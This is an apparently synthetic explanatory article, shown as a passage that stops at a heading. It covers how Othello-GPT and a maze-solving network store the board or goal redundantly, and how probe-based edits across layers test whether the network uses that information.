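# Redundant and multi-layer encoding of world state in game-playing and maze-solving networks

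## What it means for a network to store a board or a goal location in several places

Researchers studying how neural networks represent their surroundings often use networks that play board games or move through mazes. In these small settings, they know every fact the task depends on, such as which disc lies on which square or where the reward is. These facts make up the world state. The network receives only a list of moves or a picture, and it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, before producing an output. Since 2022, several groups have found parts of the world state in the activations of networks for Othello, chess and mazes, overwritten them while the network ran, and checked whether the next move changed to match.

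Often the same fact appeared in more than one place in the network. Because of this redundancy, the network's behaviour can survive the loss or change of one of those places. An experimenter who changes only one place may therefore see no effect, or half the expected effect, even though the network depends on the fact.

### The two kinds of network

*Emergent World Representations* by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) presents the founding case, a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million randomly generated games to predict a legal next move. Its only input was the sequence of squares played, drawn from 60 possible squares because the four centre squares start full. It was not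 given the rules or a picture of the board. Because later moves can flip a disc, the colour of a square can't be determined just from the move that filled it. The trained network, Othello-GPT, still ranked an illegal move first only 0.01% of the time on games outside its training data.

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Each move occupies one token position, and each token position has its own running vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. At the start this vector encodes the move itself. The network has eight layers, and at every token position each layer adds two vectors to the stream. One comes from attention, which gathers information from the residual streams of the same and earlier positions (a causal mask keeps later positions out). The other comes from a small network called an MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, which works on one position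 at a time. Write h(l) for the stream after layer l, a(l) for the attention output and m(l) for the MLP output. Then

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

and, working back to the start,

h(l) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(l) + m(l).

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this form because it splits the network's computation into separate contributions. An early layer's contribution stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. The MLP works on one position at a time, so only attention moves information between positions. The prediction comes from the last token position after the last layer. For a 20-move game, the activations form a grid of 8 layers by 20 positions, with a vector in each cell.

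The best-known maze agent, studied by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, is a convolutional network with no token positions. At each time step, it receives a 64×64-pixel colour image of a maze and passes information forward through 15 convolutional layers to choose one of five actions, which are a step in any of four directions or no step. The goal is a piece of cheese. Each layer produces a stack of grids of activations, called channels, with one value per location in the image. Each value depends on a small patch of the previous layer's grids, and the layer applies the same weights at every location, so each position in a grid still corresponds to a place in the maze. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels of 16×16 values, or 32,768 numbers. The network also has residual additions, in which a block of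 layers computes a change and the network adds it to the block's input before passing the sum on.

### Probes and edits

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a finished network's activations at one place to predict one fact about the world. For a square on the Othello board, the probe predicts black, white or empty. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector by a matrix of learned weights and picks the answer with the highest score, so it works only when the fact corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A nonlinear probe, usually a network with one hidden layer, can recover facts encoded in more complicated ways.

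On Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues' linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Their nonlinear probes got 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer, against about 26% on the untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later traced the failure of the linear probes to their labels. When they replaced black and white with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, so a poor probe score is weak evidence that a network doesn't encode a fact.

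A high probe score can also mislead, for reasons Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*. A flexible probe may memorise its training labels, so researchers compare it with probes trained on randomised labels or on untrained networks. A more serious problem is that the probe is trained separately from the network, so it can succeed by using information that doesn't affect the network's output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, imagine a layer whose activations fall into two parts, Z1 and Z2. Z1 contains the board, but the rest of the network takes its input only from Z2. A probe on Z1 would score perfectly, even though the board it found would have no effect on the output. Something close to this happens in practice. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), whose work Belinkov describes, found that probes could recover a property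 of sentences that was useless for the network's own task.

To find out whether a network uses a fact, researchers make an edit (most papers say "intervention"), changing activations while the network runs but leaving its weights and input alone. An edit's site is the layer, token position and, where relevant, channel where it is made. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a probe can decode from what an edit changes, and argue that evidence about the first does not justify claims about the second.

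Some edits only erase. In the standard recipe, amnesic probing, the researcher takes the direction w that a linear probe has learned and subtracts from the activation vector h its component along that direction:

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

Some edits remove a fact from the activations, so that a probe can no longer distinguish one answer from the other. Other edits insert a different fact, such as a black disc where there was a white one. To do this, researchers can copy activations from a run on another input (activation patching), add a vector along a probe's direction, or adjust the activations step by step until a probe's output matches the altered board. Insertion is a sharper test than removal because any damage to a network may change its moves, but only a network that uses the edited fact should switch to the moves that are legal on the altered board. For comparison, researchers run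 a null edit, in which they leave the activations unchanged and still score the output against the altered board.

### Where the copies can lie

Redundancy across layers is nearly automatic in a transformer, because each layer adds to its input and passes on the result. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes reached 90.9% accuracy at layer 0 and more than 97% at every layer from 2 onwards. They number the layers 0 to 7, whereas Li and colleagues number them 1 to 8. The copies in later layers depend on the earlier ones. The version at layer 5 is mostly the version at layer 4 passed along, so an edit at layer 4 also changes layer 5, unless something in between restores the old value.

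Othello-GPT computes a board at each token position: one at position 10, after the tenth move, another at position 11, and so on. Most discs stay the same from one move to the next, so neighbouring positions hold largely the same facts, although under the "mine" and "yours" scheme the labels swap each turn. Attention can carry these earlier boards, or the moves themselves, into the last position at any layer. An edit at the last position changes none of them, which is why Li and colleagues expected that editing a single layer would not be enough.

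In a convolutional network, the copies can be in different channels of the same layer. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer had high values at the location of the cheese, wherever it was in the maze. Because these channels are in the same layer, none is computed from another, and editing one leaves the other ten unchanged.

The safest way to catch every copy in an edit is to cover a complete cut, a set of activations through which all information from input to output must pass. Li and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, call it a "cut-off" and work out what it consists of. In a transformer, the residual streams of all token positions at any one layer form a complete cut. The last position alone is enough only after the final layer, because attention in any remaining layer can still draw on the other positions. In a feedforward convolutional network, the complete cut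 is the whole output of a layer, meaning every channel at every location. If the network has residual connections, the cut has to come after the addition, because before it a second path carries the block's input around the block. For the maze agent, the complete cut at the layer described above is all 32,768 activations, of which the 11 cheese channels hold 2,816.

If an experimenter runs a network on two Othello games of equal length and copies every activation in a complete cut from the second run into the first, the first run must then produce the output for the second game, because no information from the first game gets past the cut. But this swap replaces every fact at once. To alter one square and keep the rest, the experimenter must leave part of each vector unchanged. Success is then no longer guaranteed, since the unchanged part may contain a second encoding of that square. Edits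 that cover less than a complete cut can still succeed, depending on what the network does with the remaining copies.

### Two copies of one fact

Suppose an Othello network stores in two places, A and B, the fact that square E6 is white, and a later component takes input from both and makes a certain move likely. The effect of an edit depends on how that component combines its inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the two extreme cases as logic gates, an OR gate, where either copy is enough, and an AND gate, where both are needed. In the table below, an erasure removes the fact when E6 is white on the board, and an insertion adds it when E6 is not white.

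| Edit | Either copy suffices (OR) | Both copies needed (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Erase A only | The move stays likely | The move drops out |
| Erase A and B | The move drops out | The move drops out |
| Insert into A only | The move becomes likely | No change |
| Insert into A and B | The move becomes likely | The move becomes likely |

When only one copy is edited, the two tests disagree in both columns. Under OR, erasing A makes it look irrelevant, while inserting A makes it appear to control the move. Under AND, A looks necessary when erased but ineffective when inserted. All four results are correct, because erasing a copy tests whether it is necessary given everything else in the network, while inserting one tests whether it is sufficient. Barez and colleagues note that unchanged behaviour after an erasure does not establish that the network ignores the information, because a redundant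 copy or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour.

The same reasoning applies to edits that swap one colour for the other. If one copy of "white" is enough to produce the move, changing a single copy from white to black has no effect, but changing a single copy from black to white produces the move. An experimenter could therefore find that editing a single site works in one direction but not the other, even on the same square of the same network.

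Real networks rarely behave like such clean gates. If the later component adds up its inputs, an edit to one copy moves the output part of the way, and a stronger edit to that copy may make up for leaving the other alone. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a single-author preprint, Yavuz (2026) measured how such effects combine in three small language models. The questions needed two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons (single numbers inside the MLPs) from a run on the first step alone usually changed the preferred answer from Scar to Simba, or the equivalent for other questions. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone, as in an OR gate. But the neurons'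 effects were also nearly additive, with the combined effect somewhat smaller than the sum of the individual effects. The count of separate subsets is based on the models' scores for the two answers, not on generated text.

Erasing neurons can also affect a model's output when those neurons don't store the fact being tested. In a test on capital cities, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero, and the model's margin for the right answer over a wrong one fell by 27%. Giving the same neurons their values from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. Those values hardly varied between questions, so there was no sign that the neurons held information about the particular city. Setting them to zero had removed a constant that the answer depended on.

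A second copy sometimes appears only after the first is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, attention components that contribute little until a researcher disables the main one, then take over part of its work. In the measurements they cite from McGrath and colleagues (2023), the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. This is called self-repair, in which later components change their output in response to an edit and so reduce the edit's effect. A researcher who looks only at the network's moves cannot distinguish self-repair from two copies that were there all along. To tell them apart, the researcher has to record the second location before and after editing the first, because only a backup changes in response to the edit.

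## Othello-GPT: editing one square and watching later layers change it back

Li and colleagues edited the colour of a single disc in Othello-GPT's activations and used probes to follow that disc through the later layers. In one example from their appendix, they changed the disc at layer 5, and the probe at layer 6 showed the old colour again. When they repeated the edit at the remaining layers, the old colour stopped returning, and the network predicted the moves that were legal on the altered board. Because nearly all of their edits covered several layers, their results are strong evidence that coordinated edits work but provide much less evidence about how badly a single-layer edit does.

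### How one disc affects the legal moves

Othello begins with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, with each colour on its own diagonal. Black moves first. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc between itself and another disc of its own colour, in an unbroken line along a row, column or diagonal. A player with no legal move passes. Othello-GPT's input has no symbol for a pass, so only the moves themselves show when one player has moved twice in a row.

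An Othello game can open with E3 and then D3, where the letter gives the row and the number gives the column. Black's disc on E3 traps the white disc on E4 and turns it black. White's disc on D3 then traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white, although neither move was played on D4. Row D now has white discs on D3, D4 and D5, and row E has black discs on E3, E4 and E5. Black can play on any of the five squares from C2 to C6.

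Suppose D4 were black instead. C4 would no longer be legal, because no white disc would lie between it and the black disc on E4. D2 and D6 would become legal, because a black disc on either one would trap a white disc against D4. The other four moves would stay legal, making six in all. An edit to D4 should therefore remove exactly one move, add two and leave the rest unchanged.

### Board information at every layer

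Before looking for a board inside the network, Li and colleagues checked whether it had simply memorised its 20 million training games. They trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. On sequences it had never seen, this copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original network and 93.29% for an untrained one. For a network trained on human championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, the rate was 5.17%.

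They then trained nonlinear probes on the activations after each layer. Kenneth Li's general-audience article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, explains that each of the 64 squares had its own probe. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong after each layer.

| Layer | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games | Untrained |
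|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 11.4 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 12.4 | 26.4 |

For the network trained on random games, the probes' error of 11.3% after layer 1 means about seven wrong squares on a board of 64. This was less than half their error on the untrained network, which suggests that much of the board was already available early in the computation. Later layers made it more accurate, and by layer 7 the probes got only about one square wrong. An experimenter who wants to change one square therefore has eight layers at which to try, even at the last token position alone.

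The rise to 4.6% after layer 8 plausibly occurs because only one step remains, a linear map that turns the vector into a score for each of the 60 playable squares. The vector must still produce the right scores, but it no longer has to encode the board the network used to compute them.

Li and colleagues also grouped squares by the number of moves since their last change. The probes were most accurate on squares that had changed some moves earlier, but not too long ago. The researchers took this to mean that the network's record of a square is uncertain just after a change and fades later.

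### The edit, step by step

Suppose E6 holds a white disc and the experimenter wants the network to predict moves as if the disc were black. Call the real board B and the altered board B′. The edit has five steps.

1. Run the network on the moves so far and pause after a chosen starting layer. Take the residual stream h at the last token position.
2. Apply that layer's probe to h and compute the cross-entropy loss ℒ, which is large when the probe gives a low probability to black on E6.
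3. Change h in the direction that lowers the loss, with α as the step size:

   h ← h − α ∂ℒ(p(h), B′)/∂h

4. Put the changed vector back and run the next layer.
5. Edit the new vector in the same way, using the probe for the new layer, and continue until layer 8. Then compute the move scores.

Step 3 uses gradient descent, the same method that trained the probe. Training adjusted the probe's weights until it gave the right answer for fixed activations. The edit instead adjusts the activations, keeping the weights fixed, until the probe gives the answer the experimenter wants.

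The loss covers only the square being edited, so it does not penalize changes to other squares. Li and colleagues tried adding such a penalty, with a weight β between 0 and 0.9. The average number of wrong moves was 0.22 without the penalty and 0.19 at β = 0.3, but at other settings it ranged from 0.31 to 0.77. They concluded that the penalty did not clearly help.

Li and colleagues edited only the last token position, so the boards represented at earlier positions stayed unchanged, and attention in every later layer could still access them. They predicted this from the transformer's structure and therefore designed the procedure to edit more than one layer.

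### The disc on C4

The appendix example shows the kind of interference that Li and colleagues expected. They started the edit at layer 5 to turn a white disc on C4 black, and the layer 5 probe then classified C4 as black. When they ran layer 6 without any further change, its probe classified C4 as white again. They repeated the edit at layer 6 and the later layers, and C4 then stayed black when the next layer ran.

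The edited vector went into layer 6 and stayed in the residual stream's running sum, so what layer 6 added must have been enough to change the probe's output back to white. The readings do not show where those additions came from, and attention to the earlier positions is only one possible source.

After the full series of edits, the network's predictions changed from exactly matching the legal moves on the original board to exactly matching those on the altered board. But Li and colleagues did not report what the network would have predicted if they had edited only layer 5 and let the computation finish. The probe at layer 6 showed that the disc had reverted, but the predictions might not have reverted with it, because a probe can give the same answer for two vectors that lead the rest of the network to different moves.

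C4 is also a single case. Li and colleagues supplied 100 such cases as supplementary material but did not report in the paper how often a disc reverted or how many repeats it took before the change lasted.

### Scoring the predicted moves

For a systematic test, Li and colleagues built two sets of 1,000 cases. Each case consists of a partial game, a square to change and a new state for that square. Legal play could produce the altered boards in the first set but not those in the second. The Gradient gives boards with two disconnected blocks of discs as an example of the second kind. The altered board in the E3, D3 opening is also impossible to reach, because White's move to D3 is legal only if it turns D4 white.

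The unreachable boards help test whether the network represents the board itself or only stores information about move sequences, which the probes then convert into a board. If it only stores information about sequences, nothing inside it would correspond to a board that no sequence can produce, so its predictions should be poor after an edit to such a board.

To score a case, Li and colleagues counted the N legal moves on the altered board and took the N squares that the network ranked highest. The error is the number of illegal squares in that list plus the number of legal squares missing from it. In the D4 example, N is 6. An unedited network would rank the five squares from C2 to C6 highest, followed by some other square. If that sixth square were neither D2 nor D6, the list would contain two illegal squares and lack two legal ones, for an error of 4.

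They edited layers 4 to 8 and compared the results with the null edit.

| Altered boards | Average error with no edit | Average error with layers 4 to 8 edited |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The edit removed more than 95% of the error in both sets, and most cases had no error at all. Both lists contain N squares, so each illegal square in the network's list means a legal one is missing, and any imperfect case has an error of at least 2. With an average error of 0.12 over 1,000 cases, at most about 60 cases contained a mistake. For the unreachable boards, the limit is about 30.

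This scoring is lenient because it uses only the ranking of the squares, so a newly legal move counts as correct even at a very low probability, as long as it ranks in the top N. An earlier version of the paper used a stricter rule, which counted a square as predicted only if its probability was above 1/(2N), half the probability each legal move would have if all were equally likely. Under that rule, with edits from layer 5 onwards, the average error fell from 2.23 to 0.22 on reachable boards and from 1.76 to 0.18 on unreachable ones. The edit still removed about 90% of the error, so the main result does not depend on the more lenient scoring.

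In that version, edits based on linear probes did worse than no edit. But Nanda and colleagues later controlled the network with simple vector arithmetic after relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours".

### Edits that should leave a move unchanged

Li and colleagues also used the edit to find which squares a prediction depends on. They chose one move, edited the occupied squares one at a time, and recorded how much the move's probability fell after each edit. They called the resulting picture of the board a latent saliency map. For the network trained on random games, editing the discs that made the move legal caused the largest falls. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, which fits with expert players choosing moves for strategic reasons.

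The maps also contained gaps caused by the rules of the game. A move is legal if it traps discs along at least one line, so a move that traps discs along two lines stays legal when one of those lines is broken. In the E3, D3 example, a black disc on C5 would trap D5 against E5 and also D4 against E3. If an experimenter turned D4 black, a network that tracked the board perfectly would still predict C5.

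This kind of redundancy comes from the game of Othello itself, and would exist even if the network stored each disc in only one place. Someone who checked only C5 after editing D4 might conclude that the edit had failed, or that a second copy of D4 had preserved the move. Scoring all the legal moves avoids this mistake, because C4, D2 and D6 should all change.

### What a single edit can do

Li and colleagues tested starting the edits at different layers. They explained that edits that start too early disturb layers where the network has not yet formed a reliable representation of the board, while with edits that start too late, the probe detects the new board but too little computation remains to turn it into new moves.

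Every run continued editing through layer 8, so starting later meant both fewer edits and less computation after the first edit. The comparison cannot separate these two effects. The only run that edited a single layer appears to be the one that started at layer 8, where the network has already computed its move scores except for the final linear map. All information that reaches the output passes through layer 8, but changing the board information there comes too late to alter the moves much. That run's failure is therefore weak evidence about a single edit in the middle of the network, and the experiment did not test one at layer 4 or 5.

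Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) ran a version of that missing test in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. They trained their own eight-layer Othello network and edited one layer at a time. For each test, they took a position and two possible next moves. They ran the network on the game with the second move, then changed the layer's activations so that a linear probe's output matched the board the first move would have produced. If the edit worked, the network's scores for the following move should resemble those it gave when the first move was actually played.

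Averaged over 50 games, single edits brought the two sets of scores closer together, mostly when made in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits at the last two layers had no apparent effect, even though the probe was about 99.5% accurate there. A single edit in a middle layer can therefore change the output considerably, which Li and colleagues had thought unlikely.

The two results are hard to compare because Hazineh and colleagues measured success by cosine similarity, which compares the overall pattern of two sets of scores. An edit that moved the scores only part of the way toward the target would raise the similarity, even if some illegal moves still ranked above legal ones. Their results show that a single edit influences the scores, but not that it would reach the error of 0.12 that Li and colleagues obtained with five edits.

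Hazineh and colleagues suggested that edits fail late in the game because the network relies on surface statistics (simple correlations between moves) as the number of possible continuations shrinks. Another possibility is that attention has more unedited positions to draw on in a longer game. Their experiment varied game length and the number of continuations together, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

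Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. A network with one layer and one attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could find the board in its activations, but editing that board did not control its predictions. They concluded that shallow networks do not use the board causally. If they made the edit after the layer, where the probe took its input, a simpler explanation is that no later layer remained to use the edited board, as with an edit after layer 8 in the larger network. A network with four layers and one head can be edited between layers, and there they found results similar to those for the eight-layer network.

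The Gradient draws a stronger conclusion from the original experiment, that the higher layers predict moves from the edited activations alone, "without unwanted influence from the original input sequence". The C4 case does not support this, because the original colour came back after the first edit and it took further edits to make the change last. The earlier token positions held the original game throughout, and the repeated edits overrode whatever influence it had on the final prediction.

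## Othello-GPT again: adding a direction at every layer, and how many layers it takes

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues changed a disc in Othello-GPT by adding one fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer. This was simpler than the repeated gradient steps Li and colleagues had used, and the network's moves followed the altered board just as closely. After editing different sets of layers, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the predictions change only if the edit covers enough layers. Later tests on retrained networks suggest that one edit can sometimes be enough if it is made in the middle layers at the right strength.

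### Mine, yours and empty

The simpler edit works because the network labels each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move (s = +1) or to the opponent (s = −1). Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when s × t = +1 and white when s × t = −1.

Suppose the network stores s along some direction in the residual stream. On Black's turns, a high value along that direction means a black disc, and on White's turns it means a white one. A linear probe for disc colour uses the same weights on every turn, so over a whole game the two patterns cancel. A nonlinear probe can combine s with t, which is presumably how Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes recovered the colours.

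Nanda and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to classify each square as mine, yours or empty. These labels suit a network that predicts moves for both sides, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Hazineh and colleagues used the same labels with a network they had trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes classified correctly. It counts layers from 0, although Hazineh and colleagues count from 1.

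| Layer | Black/white/empty, original network | Mine/yours/empty, original network | Mine/yours/empty, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

Probe accuracies for the two networks differ by at most 0.1 percentage points at every layer. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports nearly the same values for the top three layers, between 99.4% and 99.5%. The probes get about six of the board's 64 squares wrong on average at layer 0, and fewer than one from layer 4 onwards.

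The 75% in the black and white column also needs explaining, because always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game gives only 61.8%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) attributes this kind of score to information about who placed each disc, ignoring later flips. When a linear probe already had that information, adding the network's activations lowered its accuracy on black and white by 0.1 percentage points but raised its accuracy on mine and theirs by 18 points. So a linear probe can read the part of the board that depends on working out the flips only when the discs are labelled mine and theirs.

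Whether a square is empty is much easier to compute than who owns its disc. Each move names a square, and a filled square never becomes empty again, so the network only has to collect the moves played so far. To trace how the first layer's attention does this, Nanda and colleagues passed the vector for each move through an attention head's weights and compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862 (−1 means exactly opposite directions). The attention heads were in effect adding "not empty" to later token positions. A probe's accuracy on empty against filled squares rose from 76.8% just before the first attention step to 98.9% just after it.

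Some of these heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so each head attends to every other move in the sequence. This gives the network an initial estimate of who owns each disc, which later layers must correct for flips.

### Adding the direction

For each square, a linear probe has three directions, one each for mine, yours and empty. To turn an opponent's disc on E6 into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues took the "mine" direction w for E6 and added a multiple of it to the residual stream x:

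x′ = x + αw

They repeated this edit at every layer, using that layer's own probe and a number α to set the edit's strength. Unlike a gradient edit, this edit adds the same vector however strongly the residual stream already encodes the old state, so the experimenter has to choose α well.

They tested it on 1,000 cases and counted errors the same way Li and colleagues did. They also added a second kind of edit, which erases a disc by pushing its square towards "empty".

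| Change to the board | Average error with no edit | Gradient edit | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Since an imperfect case has an error of at least 2, at most about 50 of the 1,000 flips and about 10 of the 1,000 erasures left any mistake. The erasures are more surprising because the input still contains the move that filled the erased square, and attention can fetch that move from an earlier token position at any layer. In training, a square that had been played on was never empty. The network's predictions still followed the edited board, which suggests that the later computation relies on the "empty" direction without checking it against the list of moves, at least when the edit covers every layer.

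Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, repeated the experiment on 1,000 new cases. They edited every layer at the last token position and again brought the errors close to zero. The result held when they changed several squares at once by adding their vectors. But they tried every combination of ten strengths on each test case. If they kept the best combination each time, their scores show that some strength works for nearly every case, but not that one fixed strength works for all of them. They didn't compare different sets of layers.

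The directions for different squares also overlap, so an edit can change more than the experimenter intended. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) trained another copy of the network on 5 million games and edited a white disc on A1 to black, which should have left the legal moves unchanged. According to the probes, the edit also turned B2 black, and the network then gave the legal move B4 a low probability. Lee and colleagues used a probe that learns one vector for each square and another for each state, and found that about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors belonged to adjacent squares on the board. An edit that produces wrong moves may therefore have failed because it also changed other squares, even if the network holds no second copy of the edited disc.

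### How many layers an edit needs

In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues varied which layers they edited and found that the error rate depended on the choice. They concluded that the network changes its predictions only if enough layers are edited. They offered two hypotheses for why, but the sweep doesn't decide between them. Information written by earlier layers may stay in the residual stream, where the network can still use it after an edit, or later layers may counteract the edit through self-repair.

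There is also a simpler possibility, which follows from the formula. Nanda and colleagues report that the probes at different layers have similar directions. Baldwin found the same in a practical way, by training a probe at one layer and using it at another. The probe from layer 6 (counting from 1) read the early layers about as well as the probes trained on those layers, and it became less accurate only at layers 7 and 8. Because the residual stream is a running sum, vectors with similar directions add up. If an experimenter adds αw at k layers in a row, the stream ends up with a total push of roughly

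kαw

plus whatever the later layers do in response. Editing more layers therefore also means editing more strongly. Unless the experimenter chooses a new α for each set of layers, a comparison between one layer and eight cannot show whether the network needed more sites or just a bigger push.

Editing a single layer can sometimes be enough if the strength of the edit is tuned. As Baldwin describes it, Nanda's first informal test, in March 2023, reversed a square's direction at only one layer. The newly legal moves became more likely, but stayed much less likely than the moves that had been legal all along. Baldwin then changed two discs at once by adding vectors at layer 4 alone, with what he calls minimal tuning. In the example he shows, the moves that had become illegal disappeared from the predictions and the newly legal ones became as likely as the rest. He also reports near-ideal results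 from placing a disc on an empty square with a single-layer edit. He gives no average error for these examples, so they can't be compared with the 0.10 from edits at every layer.

Baldwin tested a more drastic edit on a larger scale. He used the inverse of the probe's matrix to turn a complete target board into a vector of 512 numbers, then replaced the residual stream after one layer with that vector. He did this about 28,000 times, with boards taken from a different game, and measured how much probability the network gave to illegal moves. The results were cleanest at layers 4 and 5. When he replaced the stream too early, the board mostly reverted to the one from the real game, and when he replaced it too late, the new vector lacked other information the network needs to compute moves.

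In the C4 example from Li and colleagues, the original colour might have returned from an unedited part of the same vector or from earlier token positions. Baldwin replaced the whole vector, but apparently only at the last position, since he attributes the remaining noise to attention inputs from the real sequence. If so, when his early-layer replacements failed, the old board could have come back only through attention to positions that still held the original game. This shows that attention alone can restore most of a board when enough layers remain, though it doesn't rule out other causes in smaller edits.

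*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether a single activation vector holds a second copy of the board state. The researchers trained a probe for each square at layer 5, with 99.4% accuracy. They then removed the probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes were 33% accurate, the same as random guessing among three states, and the researchers concluded that the network's representation of the board is unique.

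That conclusion is broader than the test, which covers only linear encodings at one layer and would not detect an unedited copy at another token position. The 33% is also too low for ordinary accuracy, because guessing each square's most common state gives about 62%. The researchers may have weighted the three states equally, or the second probe may have trained poorly. With those reservations, the result makes it less likely that edits fail because of a spare linear copy in the same vector, and leaves other positions and later layers as the main remaining candidates.

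How many layers an edit needs also depends on the fact being changed. Baldwin trained another network on games in which the player chose the legal move closest to a particular corner 80% of the time. A linear probe could read the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy. Yet when he edited the preference at a single layer, the network returned to its original predictions. Repeating the edit at several layers made a move near the new corner the most likely one, though the move the network had originally favoured remained more likely than the other legal moves. The probes also showed that the edit disturbed the network's representation of the board, which later layers then restored. A likely reason the single-layer edit failed is that the discs already on the board reveal the preference, so a later layer that still has access to the real board can infer the old corner again.

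Editing whose turn it is works differently. When Baldwin switched the turn at layer 1, the middle layers computed a new board with most of the owners swapped. One edit in the early layers was often enough to change many squares, because the network had not yet worked out the owners and used the edited turn to do so. Edits at later layers had to be stronger to have the same effect.

### Where the board is complete

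Hazineh and colleagues examined the attention heads to explain why their single-layer edits had failed at the last two layers. Almost all the heads in layers 3 and 4 (counting from 1) followed either the current player's moves or the opponent's. The share was about 87% in layers 5 and 6 and roughly a quarter in layers 7 and 8. Heads in the early layers also attended to moves from the whole game, while those in later layers concentrated on recent ones.

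From this they inferred that the network has largely finished computing the board by layer 5, and that edits fail in deeper layers for this reason. The probe accuracies fit the first part, since they hardly rise after that layer. Explaining the failed edits also requires the fact that the moves are nearly finished, since editing a finished board would still matter if later layers were using it. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final linear map to the residual stream after each layer, to find out which moves it would have predicted had it stopped there. The top prediction was illegal 21.5% of the time after the first layer, 4.9% after the fifth, 1.5% after the sixth and 0.4% after the seventh. So when an experimenter changes the board after the seventh layer, the network has already turned the old board into moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) gives a similar account of its own edits, which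 worked at the first seven layers, while an edit at the eighth could only remap the output.

This also explains most of why edits worked in Hazineh and colleagues' deeper networks but not in their one-layer network. A probe could read the board after the first layer about equally well in networks of one, four and eight layers. The one-layer network therefore had roughly as good a representation of the board as the eight-layer network has after its first layer, but no later layers to improve it or turn it into moves. Depth seems to matter because it separates the layers that compute the board from those that use it, and only an edit between the two can change the moves.

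### A direction for discs that have just flipped

Nanda and colleagues also found information about a disc's owner outside the board representation, by training another set of linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Since most squares don't flip on any given move, they scored these probes with F1, which combines the share of flipped discs a probe finds with the share of its predicted flips that are correct. The score was 75 out of 100 at layer 0, 95 at layer 3 and 97 at layer 5.

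They then tested whether the network uses this information. They picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the stream, without adding anything along "mine" or "yours". If the network uses the "flipped" direction, it should now predict the moves that would be legal if the disc had kept its old colour. The average error fell from 1.69 with no edit to 0.49, a reduction of about 71%. Edits along the "mine" and "yours" directions had reduced the error by about 96%.

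One reading is that the network stores the disc's owner twice, once directly and once as a change from the previous board. But every disc that has just flipped belongs to the player who made the move, so for the next player it is always "yours". A probe trained to find flipped discs could therefore pick up part of the "yours" direction, and subtracting the "flipped" direction would then also subtract some of "yours". To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to remove the overlap between the directions before making the edit.

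Nanda and colleagues were surprised to find the "flipped" direction. A program could track the board by starting from the opening position and applying each move's flips in order, but a transformer that handled one move per layer would need about 60 layers for a full game, and Othello-GPT has eight. They took the direction as a hint that the model uses a different method.

### Legal moves that appear before the board

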